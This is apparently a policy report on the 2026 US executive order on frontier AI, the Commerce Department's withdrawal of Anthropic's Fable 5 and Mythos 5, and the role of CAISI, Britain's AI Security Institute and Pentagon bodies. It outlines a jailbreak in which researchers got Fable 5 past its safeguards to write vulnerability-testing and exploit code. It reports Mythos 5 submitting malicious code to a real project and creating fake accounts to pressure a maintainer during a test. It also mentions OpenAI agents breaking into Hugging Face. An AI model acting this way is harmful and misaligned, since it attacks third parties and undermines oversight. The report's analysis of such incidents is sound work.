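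Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
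2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can strengthen their defences early.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. Many news reports described the period as a 30-day review before public release. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement.

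The benchmark would improve the analysis, since officials would have to test a model before classifying it. But it covers only hacking, and a score for what a model can do does not settle whether its release is acceptable. The order has no procedure for cases where the testers and the developer disagree on day 30. It also does not require the NSA director to give written reasons or get a second opinion.

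The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order came with no new money and did not specify who would do the technical work. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body with the most testing experience, had only a consulting role through its parent institute. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

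### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on the same day. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company was giving only to selected organisations, but has much stronger safeguards. The main ones are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. American export rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

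Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department has used private letters of this type fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's action was the first time the government had used export controls to limit the release of a frontier model.

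Reporters who saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg, in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he named a fear of use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The accounts can both be right, because he stated the danger in the regulation's terms but gave no facts to show that it was real. Directive 203 bars intelligence analysts from writing this way, but it binds only them, and Lutnick runs the Commerce Department.

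The fullest official explanation came five weeks later, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified at a House budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said that a letter of this kind did not need such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have reviewed an application for an export licence, so the government imposed the requirement with less scrutiny than it would have applied to a licence application.

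Kessler was referring to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June, during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the order applied to only one company's models.

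Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump approved the action.

Unnamed people on the two sides gave Axios conflicting accounts of the last few hours. An official said the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. A person close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and that nobody had objected. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for a "lack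 of seriousness" and said officials would have left it alone if it had fixed the problem or paused access.

The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order. Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass because Anthropic gave it only to organisations it trusted. Another motive reported at the time, concern about who had access to Mythos, fits better. According to The Washington Post, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to act on an older worry, and the evaluation Kessler described may have existed before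 Jassy called. It may also have been put together overnight, and Kessler's testimony is consistent with either.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on an international agreement about exports of military and dual-use technology, is one of the few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government who have read the Amazon report. Anthropic gave her a copy. According to her description in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers gave three Claude models batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked them to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used a process with several manual steps to get it to write scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix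 and test flaws every day.

Anthropic's account changed slightly as it learned more. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. By 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that when it gave the same tasks to other models, weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

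These results come from the company with the most to lose, but they are specific enough for others to check, and dozens of security specialists made similar claims in an open letter. The official reason for the order was to keep Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence, which achieves little if a Chinese model that anyone can download does the same work.

The government's concern could still have been justified. By Heuer's test, a demonstration on easy tasks is weak evidence, because it fits both a harmless gap in the safeguards and a serious one that the researchers had only begun to explore. Trying the same prompts on attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out would have distinguished the two. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. Officials told the company that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, but they have published no test of their own.

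Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The company warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It seems nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak would have to be to justify recalling the model, so officials and the company had to argue about it on a Friday afternoon, after the model was already public.

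Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, who prepared them, whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and what would lead it to restore access. These questions are a good checklist for any decision of this sort, and would have been more useful before the order of 12 June.

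### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. Talks had stalled by the following Tuesday, but in another letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations on an approved list and to Anthropic's foreign employees. He said appropriate safeguards were in place and that he could change the restrictions again if circumstances changed, according to Axios, which saw the letter (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the public lost access.

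At least three things had changed by then. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Officials had also gained time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one had told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which might take a few weeks.

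If the classifier persuaded Lutnick, the original fear was about the jailbreak, and a fix on 12 June might have been enough. If the promises persuaded him, the government had used a security power to win a concession. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extraordinarily strong. That would count against the original decision, since Kessler named CAISI as the place where such risks are assessed. But the public knows of CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, and the testers may have reached it after the order.

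During the talks, Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Moussouris's description of manual steps suggests a low score on the third, while the fourth is harder to judge.

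If both sides had used such a scale on 12 June, they could at least have seen where they disagreed. But in experiments on ODNI's rating scale, trained people differed widely over the same document, and here the raters would include a company whose product was at stake. The scale would also need a rule for when to act, since a secretary of commerce could not decide from a rating of "moderate" alone.

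### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to release them to everyone. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which it said had requested the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

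On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. Politico, as summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, reported that OpenAI had consulted the White House's science policy and cybersecurity offices. Nobody cited a legal power, and the administration did not need one while OpenAI agreed.

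There is even less evidence for the limits than for the June withdrawal. OpenAI says it showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch, but no official has said publicly which abilities justified a delay. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 had reached that level, but the classified benchmark meant to measure this was not due until August.

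If officials really did test the models in twelve days, the 30 days that Trump accepted in place of 90 may be enough to review a model from a cooperative company.

### A framework that stayed secret

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August, and a White House official told Semafor that the work was finished on time. The order had said that agencies would design the framework "with AI developers", but people familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so smaller developers and the public do not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its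 AI rulebook private* (2026).

The known definition of a covered model comes from people briefed at the White House. They told Axios that the model must be closed (its developer does not release it for others to download and run), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. There was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". A month later, an unnamed source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios's sources also said that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

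Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. This is realistic, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and Chinese developers would not volunteer for American tests. But it leaves a gap in the reasoning behind the June order, because officials withdrew Fable 5 for work that, according to Anthropic's evidence, an open Chinese model could do, and then wrote a framework that does not restrict such models.

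The framework also has no standard for reporting incidents publicly. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. A review timed to a model's release would miss such an accident if it happened while a company was still testing.

### Arbitrary licensing, or a workable start

Critics on the left and the right describe what happened as licensing without a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has watched Anthropic lose its best products will not refuse a "voluntary" request, and warns that a president could secretly favour one firm or political party with early access. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise treats the order as an involuntary approval system from the day Trump signed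 it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and of expert staff, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted.

The critics' best evidence came from Kessler. When asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the order. There is also a basis for suspecting the government's motive in Anthropic's case. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude, and a federal judge ruled the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. None of this shows that the jailbreak was a pretext, and Sacks said publicly that the administration valued Anthropic's technical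 abilities and thought the problem should be easy to solve.

Many critics accept that some review is needed. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted as this one did in June. Anthropic wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases.

The argument for speed is also good, because officials can reverse a needless shutdown but cannot undo an attack on a bank or a hospital. If leaving a dangerous model public would do twenty times as much harm as withdrawing a safe one, withdrawal makes sense when the chance of danger is above about 5 per cent (1 in 21). A report from Amazon might well justify an estimate that high. But an official who reasons this way must weigh both harms, and the shutdown was harmful. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems also lost access to it.

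The need to act quickly explains the government's conduct on the first evening much better than its conduct over the next 18 days. Officials could have acted on Friday, had another department examine the evidence over the weekend, and then told Anthropic in writing what they had found and what would end the restriction. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts reviews before release but asks for written reasons, a fixed time limit with release as the default, and an appeal to another authority.

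De Mooy also addresses secrecy, noting that for decades the government has published the thresholds at which export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid review. That reason doesn't justify hiding the time limits, the grounds for choosing partners or the number of models reviewed.

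Some members of Congress who support the NSA's role also want more openness. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised the agency's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, according to NIST, its parent institute.

Supporters of a voluntary system can point out that it already exists, that the largest American developers have joined, and that Congress had offered no alternative. Voluntary testing had also worked for some time before 2026. The system is a workable start if officials record how each review went and change the rules when they learn something, but so far outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

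### What the public record contains

These analytic steps are publicly documented, through official texts, testimony or letters that reporters have seen:

- Officials named the harm they feared in June, which was use of the models by foreign military intelligence.
- The executive order made one official, the director of the NSA, responsible for deciding which models are covered.
- Lutnick reconsidered the June decision and withdrew it, referring to a new evaluation of the risk.
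- Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and published the results.

Others are absent from the record, even where one would expect to find them:

- A review by other departments before the June order. Kessler said that there was none.
- The facts behind the order, in the letter or in any later government statement.
- An estimate of how likely the harm was, or of what the shutdown would cost defenders.
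- Conditions for restoring access, set out when the restriction began.
- A government test of rival models against the same standard as Fable 5.
- Official reasons for limiting GPT-5.6 and for clearing it twelve days later.
- Anyone with the job of arguing against the proposed action.

Some things cannot be known from outside, because the papers are classified or unpublished, or because no paper could settle them:

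- Whether CAISI or the NSA had written an assessment of Fable 5 before 12 June, and whether it supported the order.
- What Trump, Bessent and Lutnick read or heard before they acted, apart from Jassy's warning.
- What the classified benchmark measures, and which models have met its threshold.
- Whether reviewers under the August framework record dissent or look back at their earlier decisions.
- Whether withdrawing Fable 5 prevented an attack. Even the officials who ordered it may never find out.

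## The bodies that analyse advanced AI for governments

In July 2026, when members of the House asked who had evaluated the risk behind the order against Fable 5, the official in charge of export controls named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI has a small budget and no law of its own, and has had no permanent director since July. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget. Congress has told the Pentagon to form a committee on AI more advanced than today's, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee has met.

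| | CAISI | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test advanced models for safety and abilities | Prepare the Pentagon for AI beyond today's |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | Section 1535 of the 2026 defence law, until 31 December 2027 |
| Staff and money | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; acting director | Senior officials with other jobs; no dedicated staff or budget |
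| Access to models | Developers give it voluntarily | The law grants none |
| Product | Evaluations, few of them public since June | A report due on 31 January 2027, partly public |
| Recipient | Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Congress's defence committees |

### CAISI's year

The centre began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Leading developers agreed at the time to share details of their models with it. It is part of NIST, the government's standards and measurement institute. The Trump administration kept the centre but renamed it, and asked it to write guidelines for federal agencies to use in evaluating AI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Proposals to expand it still call it CAISI,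 though a House bill would change the full name to Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, points out that no statute authorises CAISI. A new administration could therefore change the centre's job without asking Congress. In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

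CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. CAISI has still published assessments of Chinese models, so the halt seems to apply mainly to American ones.

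CAISI's staff may also soon report to the White House. In October the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) said they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, while a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Lutnick's department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

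Some people expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall had a similar argument in 1949 about how close analysts should be to the people they serve, and the events of June partly support both sides. CAISI already belonged to the department that issued the order against Anthropic, yet the order contained no technical facts, so CAISI's place in the department did not make its work visible in the decision. An evaluator who works for the White House, however, will find it harder to call a model safe once the president has approved withdrawing it.

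The move would also bring CAISI's officials closer to the president, but not to the NSA's director and Lutnick, who formally decide. Kratsios and Cairncross are only consulted on the benchmark's design.

In October, Trump named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan 2026) lists two more leaders and notes that the force has no statutory authority. Trump also put Clayton in charge of AI policy as "AI czar", with the job of coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead.

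His office also sets the analytic standards and oversees the council that writes the agencies' joint estimates. Kent wanted to keep such jobs separate. An official responsible for keeping the country ahead in AI has a personal stake in what analysts say about China's progress, and the analysts will know about that stake.

### From a test result to a decision

A test can show whether a model can find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. Before restricting the model, an official also needs to know whether attackers could do the same with another model, who is likely to try, and what defenders would lose from the restriction. Testers can answer the first question by giving other models the same tasks. The other two require intelligence about attackers and an estimate of the loss to defenders, which a testing centre is poorly placed to supply.

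Testing a model cannot measure the danger Lutnick cited in June, which was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would get hold of it. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that evaluating the risks had been CAISI's job. He was either attributing an intelligence judgement to the testers or describing only part of the evaluation.

His testimony is probably the closest thing on record to a case of CAISI's work reaching a cabinet official. But the evaluation is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained scores, an opinion about the danger or a recommendation, or whether Lutnick read it himself. A second possible case comes from Anthropic's account of the talks later in June, in which CAISI's researchers judged the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. The researchers' opinion about quality goes further than a score, but it doesn't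 cover whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and nobody has shown that it changed his mind.

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its data and then sets national safety standards, so a test result has a known consequence. CAISI also runs tests, but there is no rule for what should follow a bad result.

Some important questions can't be settled by any single test, such as whether automating AI research is speeding up progress. AI companies are trying to have models do most of the work of building better models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of such companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately slow this down. A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case and found mixed evidence on whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested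 that models had been improving faster since Mythos, but independent benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August.

An official considering a slowdown needs someone to explain why the two measures differ and which one to trust more. Technical evaluators could do this well, but CAISI has no formal duty to brief senior officials on such questions.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

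The British institute started with £100 million, about $125 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. Like CAISI, the institute depends on developers for early access to their models. Anthropic lists it among the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

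In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an inquiry into one of its own tests. In July it had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

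This is more informative than a benchmark score because it tests whether the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. But a minister would still need an estimate of how often the model might behave this way with ordinary safeguards on. Others have drawn the wider conclusions. The Institute for Progress, for example, cites the British incident, along with others at OpenAI and Anthropic, as evidence that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models. There is no clear public record of the finding reaching a particular minister or affecting a decision.

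### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

For the Pentagon, Congress instead made the decision-makers responsible for the analysis. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a database copy of the provision, lists the holders of thirteen posts as members of a committee. The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officer of each armed service, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief.

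The committee's first duty is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach artificial general intelligence. The section doesn't define the term, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The committee must also forecast how AI will develop, assess what rivals might do with it, work out how it would affect American commanders, and propose ways for people to override it. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the resulting report, so outsiders will be able to judge the reasoning, which they couldn't do with most papers from the Office of Net Assessment.

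The law required the committee to exist by 1 April 2026 and to meet at least every three months. The available evidence does not show that it has done either:

- On 3 March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter is in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). No reply is public.
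- On 14 May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who is a member by law, gave Congress eight pages of testimony. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, does not mention the committee.
- By 30 June no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set it up or held a meeting, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

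Eight weeks before the report is due, it is still not publicly known whether anyone has met to discuss it. The committee may nonetheless exist, since the law does not oblige the Pentagon to announce meetings, and Stanley was there to promote his own office's work.

Even if the Pentagon met every deadline, Basumallik and colleagues expect the committee to hold only three or four meetings before reporting. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later. They note that the committee will last another eleven months after the report with nothing specific to produce, and suggest that members of Congress use that time to press for implementation through letters and hearings.

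The committee's members can carry out the policy they write, an advantage over Andrew Marshall's office, which depended on a secretary reading its papers. But most of them lead organisations that will want money for AI projects or fear losing money to those projects. No member has the job of questioning the others' assumptions. The under secretary for policy is not among the posts listed for membership, although Hegseth can add people.

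Banks's letter suggests how the committee could do better. He wants it to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models, find out how Chinese officials think about the risks of advanced AI, and ask whether either side could gain a lasting lead by using AI to improve AI. He also asks how well the Pentagon could detect secret Chinese development, for example from power use or chip shipments. Marshall's analysts asked similar questions about the Soviet Union, including how the Soviets saw the balance.

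One of his questions is how well officials can predict the abilities of Chinese models before release. The committee could answer it by keeping a record of forecasts. Before each major Chinese release, analysts could estimate the probability that the model will pass each of a set of named tests, then calculate the Brier scores of their forecasts afterwards. Chinese companies release models often enough that the record would be useful within a year or two.

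### The Pentagon's AI offices

The Pentagon has adopted AI much faster than it has staffed the office that oversees it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and management for Congress. The audit found that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Three months later, Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. He also said that other AI tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February.

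The vacant posts suggest that Pentagon leaders put their effort elsewhere, though they don't prove that nobody checked these systems, since commanders and engineers also test what they use. In a strategy memo in January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true in a particular war, but an oversight office ought to test such assumptions, and an office with three people can hardly do so across a department with about three million staff.

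Another section of the 2026 law orders a team led by Stanley's office to write a common standard for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the standard isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, although companies release new frontier models many times a year. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it annually, so the rule could miss a powerful system with a few dozen users. The team must brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone, a safeguard that doesn't apply to the steering committee.

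In the autumn the Pentagon changed the name of Stanley's organisation from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website lists only Stanley and his deputy, whereas earlier versions named other officials. Spokespeople would not say who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for following a battle and directing forces. An unnamed source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and suggested that several other senior jobs were vacant.

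The new name changes no law, and Stanley said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. In practice, it weakens accountability, because a member of Congress who wants to know what became of the auditors' finding can no longer learn from the website who is in charge of what.

### A chief adviser on AI risk

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists before the events of 2026, proposes a centre much larger than CAISI, called CAISI+. Its director would by law be the principal adviser on AI risk to the president and the National Security Council, where the president's senior security advisers meet. The director could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief and call emergency meetings of the council's committees.

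Such an adviser would have been useful in June, when the best-documented warning to reach the White House came from the head of Amazon during a call about something else. The adviser would at least have given the president a technical assessment without holding shares in the companies. The memo also proposes outside reviews. Congress's auditors would examine the centre after three years, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge its technical rigour. Few of the older roles had provisions for outside review.

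But the Daily Brief is a poor place for uncertain technical findings, because its short articles leave little room for doubts, as they did on Iraq. A director who can both write the warning and summon the meeting also has a reason to overstate the danger, since warnings attract more attention and money than reports that a model is harmless. Congress could require every warning to include a probability and the strongest argument against the warning.

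A legal title may not protect the adviser either. The acting chair of the National Intelligence Council lost his post in 2025 after his analysts stood by their conclusion on Venezuela. CAISI lost two directors in 2026.

### More money and direct advice

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The figures under discussion vary widely:

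| | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| House science committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million |
| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |
| CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

Much of the set-up cost of CAISI+ would go towards a computing centre secure enough to hold companies' models. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Without a secure site, CAISI+ could not safely do those tests, however many people it hired.

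Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, calls its $20 million "insufficient". He offered the $100 million amendment but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know how much CAISI needed. That is a fair objection to setting any exact figure, but a weak objection to spending more than $10 million, because CAISI's job has grown while its budget has barely changed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

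Funding alone might not attract those experts. Mahmood reports that most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025 and the highest at about $250,000, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. New officials must also usually sell most of their shares in technology companies. Mahmood proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This would suit CAISI less well than an agency that needs help using AI, because a reservist at CAISI might test a model made by their employer's competitor.

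The stronger objection is that a centre which advises a company on safety and then reports on its models to the president may be reluctant to find fault with measures it recommended. A company may also tell the centre less if it expects its answers to reach officials with power over its products. The Institute for Progress says that reforms should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and the June order shows how quickly a technical finding can become grounds for a shutdown. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring CAISI to put its advice to companies and to the government in writing, and to publish both after a delay.

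### A small office to watch for trends

Mahmood wants the government to get better at foresight, as well as to hire experts and adopt AI faster. Mahmood argues that a small team could have predicted the energy shortage now slowing the AI industry by tracking how much computing power AI training required. The paper's proposal is for Congress to fund and authorise CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats as centres for such work, and to give them some influence over other agencies.

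The proposal would cost little and addresses a real gap, because officials in June did not agree on what the next models could do. But the energy example was chosen with hindsight. Analysts who followed computing trends and were right are easier to remember now than those who expected demand to level off. An office that made many predictions would get some right by luck, as the Office of Net Assessment probably did. It would therefore need to publish numerical forecasts and score them, but Mahmood's key recommendations concern funding, legal authority and influence.

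The paper also gives horizon-scanning a political purpose, "proactive deregulation", which means finding rules to abolish before they slow the industry. That may be good policy, but an office with this task has a reason to look for trends that regulation would obstruct and to overlook dangers that might require more regulation. Team B's sponsors made a similar mistake when they commissioned a search for one kind of evidence.

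A proposed amendment published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have given the Pentagon's AI chief a standing duty to prepare for artificial general intelligence. Unlike the steering committee, this duty would not have expired in 2027. But the AI chief's main job is to spread AI through the armed forces, and the same official would have had to report that some of it was not ready.

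### Independent assessment under the June order

The last proposal would give the testing of a model, before the NSA's director decides whether it is "covered", to federally funded research centres. These are non-profit institutes, such as MITRE, that work for the government under long contracts and can't take money from AI developers. The proposal comes from a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). According to the memo, the NSA helps to set the classified benchmarks and also rules on which models meet them, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to notice if it makes a technical mistake.

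Under this process, the agencies would write the benchmarks, as the order already requires. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign a research centre to test it, and the developer would give the centre access. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers and keep the logs. It would then report whether the model exceeds or falls short of each threshold, or whether the result is undetermined, and describe its methods and their limits. The NSA's director would make the final decision.

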